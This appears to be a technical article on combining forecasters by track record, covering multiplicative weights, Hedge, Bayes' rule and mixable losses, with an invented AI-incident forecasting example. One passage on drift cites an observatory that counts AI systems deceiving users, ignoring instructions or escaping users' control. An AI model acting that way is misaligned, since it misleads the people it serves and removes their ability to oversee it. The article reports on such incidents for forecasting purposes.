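# Weighting forecasters by their record: multiplicative weights and calibrated AI risk estimates under changing conditions

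## The forecasting problem: experts, scores and changing conditions

Prediction with expert advice is a branch of machine learning that studies how to combine forecasts from several sources into one, round after round, when nobody knows at the start which source to trust. An expert is any source whose forecasts can be scored, such as a person, a group, a statistical rule, a market or an AI model. The best-known algorithms keep a weight for each expert and, after every outcome, multiply it by a factor that depends on the expert's latest score. The survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012) presents this rule as one simple scheme behind algorithms in many fields. Its forecasting uses include weather prediction and finance, according to *AdaWeather* (2026), a paper on combining weather forecasts.

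Weighting forecasters by their record is harder to apply to estimates of AI risk. Some of these estimates cover the next few months, such as the chance of a certain type of cyberattack. Others concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans.

### Why weight AI forecasts by record

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the state of AGI forecasting for RAND, a US research organisation. Some of the disagreement it describes comes from different definitions of AGI, but much of it remains when the definitions and the information are the same. Colleagues with similar training and identical data still differ widely on when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be.

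People who act on AI risk forecasts must decide how much to trust each forecaster, and credentials don't settle this. AI researchers know the technology but are not trained forecasters, while superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, lack the researchers' technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise on AGI. The obvious alternative is to weight forecasters by their track records, at least on questions whose outcomes become known.

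Builders of risk models face a similar choice. These models break a possible harm into steps and assign each step a probability. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the field still lacks a principled way to select and combine evidence. They suggest keeping several models and averaging the results. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already do this with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that predict better.

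The weights also have to change over time, because opinions and conditions change. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. No outcome has yet shown which year's answers were better, but anyone relying on the 2022 survey would have been badly out of date on researchers' views within a year. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two interim updates that year because capabilities were changing too quickly for an annual report.

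Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop participants did not agree on how often to update, but generally wanted new evidence, and not only the calendar, to trigger an update. An algorithm that reweights experts after each outcome only partly does this, because it reacts only to evidence that comes as a scored outcome. A new capability test or a leaked document does not count until some forecast depends on it.

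### The protocol

The setting has N experts and T rounds. A round is one cycle of forecasting and scoring, and may last a day, a month or longer. For an event that either happens or does not, each round follows the order that Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, sets out:

1. Each expert states a probability that the event will happen.
2. The combiner, a person or a program, sees these N numbers and issues its own probability.
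3. The outcome arrives. Call it y, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not.
4. A scoring rule assigns a loss to every forecast, the combiner's included. Loss is a penalty, so lower is better. The combiner can use the experts' losses to set its weights for the next round.

The combiner fixes its forecast before the outcome is known. Afterwards it receives every expert's score, so even an expert with a tiny weight builds up a record.

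These steps make no assumption about how the outcomes arise. They may follow a stable probability or a changing one. In the worst case, an adversary picks them to make the forecasters' losses as large as possible. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) reasonably rejects the adversarial assumption as too pessimistic for temperatures. It is more plausible for AI-enabled attacks, where Jackson and colleagues describe attackers who shift tactics as defences and AI capabilities change.

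### Scoring a forecast

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an expert gives an incident a 10% chance. If the incident happens, the log loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. If it does not, the log loss is −ln 0.90 = 0.11, because the expert gave a 90% chance to no incident.

Brier loss is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, (p − y)². The same 10% forecast has a Brier loss of (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if the incident happens and (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Brier loss never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when an expert gives 0% to an event that happens.

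Both are in everyday use. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, scores with the Brier rule and its rival Metaculus with the logarithmic one, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note. Both rules are also strictly proper. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters who want to minimise their expected loss can do no better than to report what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report makes the expected loss higher. For the Brier rule the proof takes one line. An expert who believes the chance is q and reports p expects a loss of

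q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q.

Some natural-looking rules lack this property. Neyman gives the example of a client who pays a meteorologist for reporting a probability p of rain. The payment is p if it rains and 1 − p if it stays dry. A meteorologist who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects to earn 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, and so earns the most on average by reporting 100%. The best report is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it. This rule would work poorly for rare harms. An expert who saw a 10% chance of a serious incident would do best to report 0%, and an algorithm that weighted experts by these payments would favour those who exaggerate their certainty.

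Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so requiring a proper rule doesn't settle which one to use. Suppose an event has a true rate of 10%, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 25%. On average, the first has the lower Brier loss (0.098 against 0.113) and the second has the lower log loss (0.398 against 0.470). Someone mainly worried about forecasters who dismiss rare disasters therefore has a reason to prefer log loss, although a single confident miss can then ruin an otherwise good record.

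### An invented example

In an invented example, three experts state each month the chance that at least one serious AI incident of a given kind will appear in public reports. Expert A always says 10%, B always says 30% and C always says 60%. The true chance is 10% a month for the first 24 months, and such incidents appear in two of them. The chance then jumps to 60%. The combiner knows neither true chance and isn't told of the jump.

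Even for this question, someone has to decide which reports qualify. The tracker behind MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) already uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database along five taxonomies, and the update describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

| Expert | Stated chance | Total log loss, months 1–24 | Total Brier loss, months 1–24 | Expected log loss per month after the jump |
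|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 6.92 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| B | 30% | 10.25 | 2.96 | 0.87 |
| C | 60% | 21.18 | 8.24 | 0.67 |

A's log loss, for instance, is 2.30 for two of the months and 0.105 for the other 22. After two years A is far ahead on either score, but from month 25 onwards it is the worst of the three.

### Regret and calibration

Regret is the combiner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight:

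Regret after T rounds = (combiner's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any one expert).

If the combiner in the example averages the three forecasts, it forecasts 33.3% every month, and its log loss over the first 24 months is 11.12. The best expert, A, has a log loss of 6.92, so the combiner's regret is about 4.2.

No algorithm can guarantee a low total loss, because if every expert does badly, the combination may do just as badly. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* gives this as the reason to aim instead for low regret, which measures the combination's loss against that of the experts. Low regret is therefore worth little when all the experts are poor. Some work compares the combination with the best fixed mixture of experts, which is at least as hard to match as the best single expert.

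A method usually counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero (*AdaWeather*). The simple average in the example fails this test for as long as the rate stays at 10%, because its weights never change and its expected loss is about 0.15 higher than A's every month.

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is a separate property, measured without comparing the forecaster with other experts. Over the first 24 months, A is close to calibrated, since incidents occurred in 8% of the months to which A gave 10%, while C is poorly calibrated.

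Whether B looks calibrated depends on the period measured. About 17 months after the jump, incidents will on average have occurred in roughly 30% of all months since the start. B then looks calibrated over the whole record, although 30% was the wrong forecast in every month.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is any change over time in the event rate, the experts' skill or the kind of question asked. The jump from 10% to 60% is a change in the event rate, and real counts of AI incidents have changed about as abruptly. The Loss of Control Observatory collects cases of AI systems deceiving users, ignoring instructions or escaping users' control. It logged over 300 in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker of cyberattacks by attackers who used or probably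 used AI, lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November.

The Observatory and the hacking tracker both count reports. The Observatory relies on what users post on X, according to *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (The News International, 2026), and the hacking tracker carries a warning that its list omits attacks nobody wrote up. A rise in either count may therefore partly reflect more attention. This doesn't affect scoring if the question asks about reported incidents, because the forecasters have to predict the reporting too. But it matters a lot to anyone who reads the combined forecast as an estimate of how much harm is occurring.

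An expert's skill can change while the event rate stays the same. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models are snapshots that assume a likely path of attack and a certain state of the defences. When defenders adapt and attackers move to another path, a model that once forecast well becomes unreliable, even if the number of successful attacks is the same as before. An AI model that serves as an expert can change even more suddenly when its developer replaces it with a new version under the old name, and its record then describes only the old version.

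The mix of questions can change as well. Sarma and colleagues contrast a short, precise question, whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named benchmark by a set year, with a long, vague one, when systems will reach human-level general intelligence. An expert who is well calibrated on the first kind may not be on the second. The mix shifts even when nobody intends it. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was hard for the best models in 2020, but by 2023 they scored close to human experts. Once a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models, questions about it are hardly worth asking, and their replacements may require different knowledge. An expert's score can then fall from one year to the next solely because the questions changed.

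A running total of losses does not separate these causes, and it can be slow to reflect any of them. In the invented example, C is the best forecaster from month 25, but starts that period 14.3 points of log loss behind A and takes about 19 months on average to catch up. B, who was never right about the rate, overtakes A after about six months. On average, B then has the lowest total, and so is the best single expert in hindsight, until nearly seven years after the start.

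## The multiplicative weights update and its regret bound

### From halving to weighted voting

The simplest way to use a record is to drop every expert who has been wrong. Suppose N experts answer only yes or no, and one of them never errs, but nobody knows which. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever that majority is wrong, the algorithm drops at least half of the remaining experts, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or nine with 1,000 experts.

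If no expert is perfect, the halving algorithm eventually eliminates all of them. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) solved this in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* by shrinking an expert's weight after a mistake instead of setting it to zero. Every expert starts with weight 1, and the algorithm chooses the answer with more total weight. It then multiplies each mistaken expert's weight by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly one round changes the weights.

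If the best expert makes m mistakes, weighted majority makes at most 2(1 + η)m + (2 ln N)/η, for any η up to one half. With 1,000 experts, a best expert who errs 10 times and η = 0.5, the bound is 57 mistakes. The proof in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* tracks the experts' total weight. Each time the algorithm errs, experts with at least half of the weight erred too, so the total falls to at most 1 − η/2 of its previous value. The total can't fall below the best expert's weight, (1 − η)^m, and this limits how many mistakes the algorithm can make.

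The factor of 2 in front of m is unavoidable for a deterministic algorithm that must answer yes or no. If one expert always says yes, another always says no, and an adversary makes every answer of the algorithm wrong, then after T rounds the algorithm has made T mistakes, while one of the experts has made at most T/2. Littlestone and Warmuth removed the factor by randomising, so that if 75% of the weight is behind yes, the algorithm says yes with probability 75%. A combiner who issues probabilities can report the weighted average without a random draw.

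### Hedge

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended the method to any loss between 0 and 1. They describe a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to split each stake among several friends according to how well they have been doing. Their algorithm, Hedge, updates each weight after every round as follows:

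new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss).

The combiner then divides all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.

Freund and Schapire analyse the gambler's loss, which is the weighted average of the friends' losses. A combiner who averages forecasts does slightly better under the Brier score, because the loss of the averaged forecast equals the weighted average of the experts' losses minus the weighted variance of their forecasts. Any bound on the gambler's regret therefore also holds for the combiner.

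In the invented example, suppose the first month has no incident and the second month has one of the two early incidents. The learning rate is 0.383, the best choice for a run of 60 months.

| | A | B | C | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in month 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | |
| Forecast for month 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 33.3% |
| Brier loss (no incident) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Factor exp(−0.383 × loss) | 0.996 | 0.966 | 0.871 | |
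| Weight in month 2 | 35.2% | 34.1% | 30.7% | |
| Forecast for month 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 32.2% |
| Brier loss (incident) | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Factor exp(−0.383 × loss) | 0.733 | 0.829 | 0.941 | |
| Weight in month 3 | 31.1% | 34.1% | 34.9% | |
| Forecast for month 3 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 34.2% |

The quiet month lowers the combined forecast by about one point, and the incident raises it by two. C now has the largest weight, although its forecast is far too high for this period.

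Because the factors multiply, an expert's weight is proportional to exp(−η × total loss so far). The order of the months makes no difference, so an incident two years ago counts as much as one last month. After 24 months, A has 58% of the weight, B 37% and C 5%. The combined forecast has fallen from 33.3% to 20%, which is still twice the true rate.

### Proof of the bound

The proof for Hedge also tracks the total weight. To simplify the proof, we assume that every expert starts at weight 1 and that the combiner never rescales the weights, which doesn't change the forecasts. Let L be the best expert's total loss and H be Hedge's total loss, where Hedge's loss in each round is the weighted average of the experts' losses.

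1. At the start the total weight is N. After T rounds the best expert's weight is exp(−ηL), so the total is at least that.
2. In each round the total changes by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and their weighted average is h, this factor is at most exp(−ηh + η²/8), a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma.
3. Multiplying over T rounds, the final total is at most N × exp(−ηH + η²T/8).
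4. The lower limit from step 1 can't exceed the upper limit from step 3. Taking logarithms gives −ηL ≤ ln N − ηH + η²T/8.

Rearranging the last line gives the regret bound:

H − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The 8 comes from a bound on variance. As a function of η, the logarithm of the factor in step 2 is zero at η = 0, with slope −h there. Its second derivative is always the variance of the losses under some set of weights, which is at most 1/4 because the losses lie between 0 and 1. Integrating 1/4 twice gives the η²/8 term. Calder and Drenska (2026) obtain the same bound from a continuous version of the problem in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, also by bounding a second derivative.

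Other texts give larger constants for the same algorithm. Freund and Schapire bounded the exponential with a straight line and got √(2T ln N) + ln N when nothing is known about the best expert's loss. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derive √(2T ln N), twice the best value the bound above gives. These larger constants come from the proofs and don't mean that Hedge performs worse.

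### Choosing the learning rate

A larger η reduces the first term of the bound, (ln N)/η, because Hedge then moves away from equal weights sooner. But it increases the second term, ηT/8, because Hedge then shifts too much weight in response to single rounds.

At η = 0, Hedge is a simple average whose weights never change. With a very large η, it becomes "follow the leader", which puts all the weight on the expert with the lowest total loss so far. An adversary can exploit this. Suppose two experts have losses of 0.5 and 0 in the first round, and in each later round the expert who is ahead loses 1 and the other loses 0. The lead then changes every round, so follow the leader loses 1 each time, for a total of about T over T rounds, while each expert loses only about T/2.

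The sum of the two terms is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T). The bound is then

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For three experts and 60 months, this gives η = 0.383 and a bound of 5.7 in total, or about 0.1 a month. Small errors in η raise the bound only slightly, and even doubling or halving η from its best value raises it by a quarter, to 7.2.

The formula gives a worst-case bound. If the combiner knows in advance that the best expert will lose at most K, Freund and Schapire's analysis gives a bound of √(2K ln N) + ln N with a suitably larger η. This can help when harms are rare. If the event rate stayed at 10% for all 60 months, expert A's expected total Brier loss would be 5.4, and a combiner who knew this figure could lower the bound to 4.5. AdaHedge, a variant that sets its learning rate from the losses as they arrive, achieves a regret of roughly √(L ln N) without this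 advance knowledge, according to *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025).

Someone who tracks AI incidents rarely knows how many months the exercise will run. The doubling trick avoids the need to know by running Hedge in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each block starts from equal weights and uses the best η for its length. The total regret is at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known T. The drawback is that each restart discards the forecasters' record, which is hard to justify when outcomes are scarce.

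It is usually better to lower the learning rate as the rounds pass. In round t the combiner sets η = 2√(ln N / t) and recomputes each expert's weight from its total loss. This gives a regret of at most √(T ln N) at every T, or 8.1 for the three experts over 60 months. The bound is √2 times the one for a known horizon, and *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) listed it as the best known guarantee at the time. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) shows that the decreasing rate also does better than both the constant rate and the doubling trick in some easier cases, including when losses are random draws from a fixed distribution.

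The number of experts determines how much of this extra regret is unavoidable. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) proves, for one way of formalising the question, that the best achievable regret is strictly larger when T is unknown. For two experts, *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm whose regret is at most about 0.65√t at any time t, and proves that no algorithm can do better. With T known, the best achievable bound is 0.40√T. For very large pools, the extra regret disappears. Calder and Drenska report a 2026 algorithm by Cai and colleagues that does not need to know T and whose regret bound approaches √(t ln N / 2) as the number of experts grows.

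### Why no algorithm does much better in the worst case

Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides whether each expert's loss in each round is 0 or 1. The experts' records then don't help predict their next losses, and every algorithm has an expected total loss of T/2. But when N and T are both large, the luckiest expert's total loss is about √(T ln N / 2) below T/2, which matches Hedge's regret bound. So no algorithm can have a substantially better guarantee for a large pool.

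In forecasting terms, these experts forecast 0% or 100% at random, and their loss is the absolute gap between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 50% then has a loss of 0.5 every time, which is also the average loss of a random guess. Under the Brier score, a 50% forecast has a loss of only 0.25, so the combiner gains by forecasting 50% and the argument fails. This is why much smaller regret is possible with Brier and log loss.

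With few experts, it is possible to improve somewhat on Hedge. For three experts and 60 rounds, luck alone puts the best one only about 3.3 ahead, but an adversary who watches the standings can force a regret of about 4.1 on any algorithm. The best possible algorithm never suffers more than that. Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, give these optimal values for up to four experts. They also report that multiplicative weights with a fixed or decreasing rate can suffer regret arbitrarily close to √(T ln N / 2) for any number of experts as T grows. A better proof therefore can't close the gap between Hedge and the optimum.

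Calder and Drenska (2026) recently found that the value for five experts is 45π^(3/2)/(256√2) times √T, with a computer-checked proof in Lean (*The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*).

| Experts | Lowest possible worst-case regret | The same at 60 rounds | Hedge's bound at 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.399√T | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.532√T | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.627√T | 4.9 | 6.4 |
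| 5 | 0.692√T | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The formulas for the lowest regret are exact only in the limit of many rounds, so the figures for 60 rounds are approximate.

The information theorist Thomas Cover found the optimal strategy for two experts in 1967. It gives the trailing expert a weight equal to the chance that a fair random walk would overturn the lead in the remaining rounds, counting a tie as half. A lead of five matters little with 50 rounds left but is nearly decisive with six, yet Hedge with a fixed η gives the trailing expert the same weight in both cases. Greenstreet and colleagues turned Cover's strategy into a fast algorithm for all losses between 0 and 1. Its regret bound includes an extra 1.3, so the bound at 60 rounds is 4.4, compared with 4.6 for Hedge.

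In a strategy called COMB, the adversary ranks the experts by their record and tosses a coin each round to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones will be right. Gravin, Peres and Sivan, who solved a three-expert version of the game, conjectured that COMB is asymptotically the adversary's strongest strategy for any number of experts. This is true for up to four experts. In *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, Calder and Drenska (2026) proved that in a five-expert game that ends at a random time, the adversary does better by setting the first- and third-ranked experts against the other three. Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos independently reached the same solution in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (2026).

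COMB matches the better attack only when the top two experts are tied and the next two are also tied. The conjecture concerns a game that starts with all experts tied, so these results don't refute it directly, but Calder and Drenska have announced a separate proof that it fails for five or more experts. They also show that with six or more experts, no attack based on a single fixed grouping of the ranks is always optimal, because the best grouping depends on how far apart the experts are. The exact optimum for six or more experts is still unknown.

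A combiner still has little reason to abandon Hedge. With three experts, the best possible algorithm would improve the worst-case guarantee by about 1.6 points of loss over five years, and the relative improvement shrinks as the pool grows.

### Testing the guarantee

The proof requires no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. Freund and Schapire let an adversary choose the losses after seeing the weights, and *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* notes that the experts' opinions may be correlated in any way. The bound therefore still holds if the incident rate jumps suddenly or attackers change tactics.

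The bound needs losses with a known upper limit, so it doesn't cover log loss, which has none. A combiner could forbid forecasts below 1% or above 99%, which caps the log loss at 4.6, but the bound grows in proportion to the cap and reaches about 26 for the three experts. Unlimited losses also cause trouble for adaptive algorithms, which tune themselves. In *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) studied losses that are usually moderate but occasionally very large. They showed that a term most analyses treat as minor, often the largest single loss, can dominate the guarantees of existing adaptive algorithms, and they designed algorithms that avoid this term.

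A more serious limitation is that the guarantee is only relative to the experts in the pool. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore advise starting with a pool that contains at least one member able to handle whatever conditions arise. Adding candidates raises the bound slowly, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm. Going from 3 experts to 300 raises it from 5.7 to 13.1 over 60 rounds. If 30 of the 300 are good, a combiner who tunes η accordingly has a regret of at most 8.3 relative to the worst of those 30, since only the ratio of 300 to 30 matters.

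The starting weights can also be unequal. In Freund and Schapire's analysis, the bound on regret relative to an expert who starts with a share w of the weight has ln(1/w) in place of ln N. Someone with good reason to trust one forecaster can give that forecaster a larger starting weight, but the guarantee relative to the others is then weaker. Equal starting weights are a problem when several experts are near copies of one another, as AI models from one developer may be. Ten copies together have ten times the influence of a single independent expert until differences in their records change the weights.

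The bound also compares Hedge with a single fixed expert over the whole sequence, which is a serious limitation under drift. In the invented example, with its jump after month 24, the expected total Brier losses by month 60 are 19.5 for A, 14.8 for B and 16.9 for C, so the benchmark is B. Following A for two years and C afterwards would have given an expected loss of only 10.5, but the bound does not compare Hedge with that combination. A bound against a benchmark that switches between experts requires a different algorithm, Fixed Share.

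If losses accrue at their average rates, Hedge's total loss after 60 months is about 15, so its regret is close to zero. But its forecast for the next month is only 36%, even though the true chance rose to 60% three years earlier. Someone who checked only the regret would conclude that the system was working almost perfectly.

The guarantee is very weak for short sequences. The bound per round is √(ln N / (2T)), which is 0.21 for three experts after one year of monthly questions. A combiner who ignores the experts and always says 50% has a Brier loss of 0.25 every month, and so a regret of at most 0.25 a month. Hedge's guarantee is better than that only from the ninth month with three experts, and only after nearly four years with 300. With three experts, the bound takes 220 months, or 18 years, to fall to 0.05 a month, and more than 450 years to fall to 0.01. Weekly questions would shorten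 these times by a factor of about four, but questions about serious AI harm that resolve every week may be hard to find.

In easy conditions Hedge does much better than its bound. If the incident rate stayed at 10%, Hedge would lose only about 0.9 more than A over 60 months, while the bound guarantees at most 5.7. But the simple average of the three experts would lose 3.3 more than A, which is also within the guarantee. So the bound alone is no reason to expect weighting by record to beat equal weights over a period this long.

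If the losses are random draws from a fixed distribution, the regret of Hedge with a decreasing rate is of order (ln N)/Δ and stops growing with T. Here Δ is the average gap per round between the best expert and the second best. The gap between A and B is 0.04 a month, so (ln 3)/Δ is about 27. Ignoring constants, this is far above the five-year worst-case bound of 5.7, so assuming a fixed distribution doesn't improve the guarantee within five years for experts as close together as A and B.

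## Log and Brier scores: Bayes' rule and constant regret

Hedge's regret bound grows with √T because it must hold for any losses between 0 and 1. Log loss and Brier loss are curved, and some weighting rules use this curvature to keep regret within a small constant over any number of rounds.

### Log loss and Bayes' rule

With log loss and η = 1, the update factor exp(−loss) is the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome. An expert who said 10% has its weight multiplied by 0.1 after an incident and by 0.9 after a quiet month. Once the combiner has rescaled the weights to sum to one, the update is

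new weight = old weight × (expert's probability of the outcome) / (combined probability of the outcome).

This is Bayes' rule, with the starting weights as prior probabilities that each expert is right and the later weights as posterior probabilities. The combined forecast is the posterior average of the experts' forecasts. Here is the invented example again under this rule, with the same first two months as before.

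| | Weight of A (10%) | Weight of B (30%) | Weight of C (60%) | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Month 2, after a quiet month | 45% | 35% | 20% | 27% |
| Month 3, after an incident | 16.7% | 38.9% | 44.4% | 40% |
| Month 25, after 2 incidents in 24 months | 96.5% | 3.4% | 0.00006% | 10.7% |

The weights move much faster than Hedge's. After 24 months, A's weight is 28 times B's and about 1.55 million times C's, while Hedge still gave B 37% of the weight and C 5%. The combined forecast is now close to the true 10%.

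The proof that regret is at most ln N takes two lines:

1. Multiply together the combined probabilities of the actual outcomes in all T rounds. The rescaling cancels, so this product is the average, over the N experts, of the same product for each expert, and is therefore at least 1/N times the best expert's product.
2. Take minus the logarithm of both sides: combiner's total log loss ≤ best expert's total log loss + ln N.

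For three experts, the limit on regret is 1.10. Over the first 24 months, the combiner's log loss is 7.99 against A's 6.92, a regret of 1.06, compared with 4.2 for the simple average. The proof holds even when the loss has no upper limit, so the combiner can allow extreme forecasts. An expert who gives 0% to an event that happens permanently loses all weight, as under the halving algorithm. The proof requires a weighted average of the probabilities themselves, so it does not apply to a logarithmic pool, which averages their logarithms.

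Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* that no method can guarantee regret below ln N. For example, if one of two experts forecasts 0% and the other 100%, the combiner must give one of the two outcomes a probability of at most one half. If that outcome occurs, the combiner loses at least ln 2, while the expert who predicted it loses nothing.

### Mixable losses and the aggregating algorithm

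The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk extended this result to other losses. A loss is η-mixable if, for any weights and any expert forecasts, there is a single forecast that satisfies the following inequality whichever outcome occurs:

loss of the single forecast ≤ −(1/η) ln [sum over experts of weight × exp(−η × expert's loss)].

The right-hand side measures how much the total weight shrinks in that round. Summing it over all rounds, as in the proof for log loss, gives a regret of at most (ln N)/η. Vovk's aggregating algorithm updates the weights as Hedge does, then issues a forecast that satisfies the inequality. For log loss and η = 1, the weighted average satisfies it with equality and the algorithm reduces to Bayes' rule, as *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (Reid, Frongillo and Williamson, 2014) explains. The paper also cites Vovk's converse result that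 only mixable losses allow constant regret. The absolute gap between forecast and outcome is therefore not mixable, since the coin-toss argument showed that √T regret is unavoidable for it.

Squared loss on outcomes between a and b is mixable for any η up to 2/(b − a)², according to *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023). For the binary Brier loss (p − y)², a = 0 and b = 1, so the loss is mixable with η = 2. Regret with N experts is then at most (ln N)/2, or 0.55 for three experts.

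The limit of 2 comes from experts who disagree slightly around 50%. If two equally weighted experts say 50% + ε and 50% − ε, the best compromise is 50%, which has a loss of 0.25 whichever outcome occurs. The right-hand side of the inequality is approximately 0.25 + ε² − ηε²/2, which is below 0.25 when η exceeds 2.

To find its forecast, the algorithm calculates the right-hand side for both outcomes, g(1) for an incident and g(0) for none, and issues

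p = ½ + ½ (g(0) − g(1)).

In month 1 of the example, g(0) = 0.132 and g(1) = 0.418, so the forecast is 35.7%. Its loss is 0.413 after an incident and 0.127 after a quiet month, both within the limits. The plain average of 33.3% would have a loss of 0.444 after an incident, above the limit of 0.418. A combiner who prefers the plain weighted average can still get a constant regret bound for Brier loss, but the bound is four times as large, 2 ln N, and requires a lower rate of η = ½.

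With η = 2, A has 90% of the weight after 24 months and B nearly all the rest, and the combined forecast is 12.4%. The difference from Hedge's guarantee is large even for short sequences:

| Rounds (three experts) | Hedge's bound, any loss from 0 to 1 | Aggregating algorithm, Brier loss | Bayes' rule, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.6 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 5.7 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 600 | 18.2 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

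Under the Brier score, the guaranteed regret per month falls to 0.01 after 55 months, compared with more than 450 years under Hedge's bound. With 300 experts, it takes twelve months, rather than nearly four years, for the guarantee to become better than that of always forecasting 50%. This makes constant regret a useful guarantee for forecasts of AI incidents, which produce perhaps a few dozen outcomes. But, like Hedge's bound, it does not help in tracking a change in the event rate.

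The log and Brier versions lead to different weights, and a combiner may not know which score the forecast's users care about. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) describes a forecaster whose single stream of probabilities has constant regret under both scores. The best achievable regret grows roughly as the cube root of T if the forecasts must do well under every mixable proper loss, and it can reach T/12, with only two experts in the pool, if they must do well under every bounded proper loss. A combiner therefore needs at least a short list of scores in advance.

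### A test on bookmakers' odds

Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, tested the aggregating algorithm on probabilities converted from betting odds, using eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four for 10,087 tennis matches. The figures below are the largest amounts by which each method's total Brier loss ever exceeded that of the bookmaker leading at the time. Vovk and Zhdanov sum the squared errors over all outcomes, so their loss for a tennis match is twice (p − y)² and the guaranteed limit is ln N.

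| Method | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating algorithm | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| *Its guaranteed limit* | *2.08* | *1.39* |
| Bayes' rule (weights from log loss) | 1.06 | 4.65 |
| Follow the leader | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Simple average | 2.54 | 3.79 |

The tennis result is close to the bound, so results near the worst case do occur in practice. Bayes' rule did best on football and worst on tennis, which is possible because its guarantee covers log loss and these figures are for Brier loss. But all the differences are tiny. Even 4.65 points over ten thousand tennis matches is less than 0.0005 a match. Bookmakers compete with one another and quote similar odds, so we can learn little from this test about pools whose members disagree as widely as AI risk forecasters do.

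### What the weights mean when every expert is wrong

After 24 months, Bayes' rule gives A 96.5% of the weight. This is the probability that A is right only if exactly one of the three experts has the true, fixed rate (10%, 30% or 60%) and each was equally likely to have it at the start. The regret bound, like Hedge's, holds without these assumptions, so a combiner can rely on it without treating the weights as probabilities. In the example, treating them as probabilities would be a mistake, because the rate jumps the next month and C takes a long time to recover from a weight of 0.00006%.

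Even when no expert is right, Bayesian averaging selects a single one as the data grow, the one closest to the truth as measured by expected log loss (*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017)). If several are about equally close, the choice is largely luck. Suppose the true rate is 50%, one expert always says 40% and another always says 60%. They are equally wrong, and their average would be exactly right. But each outcome multiplies the ratio of their weights by either 1.5 or 1/1.5, so the logarithm of that ratio follows a random walk. After 100 rounds, there is a 48% chance that one of them has more than 95% of the weight.

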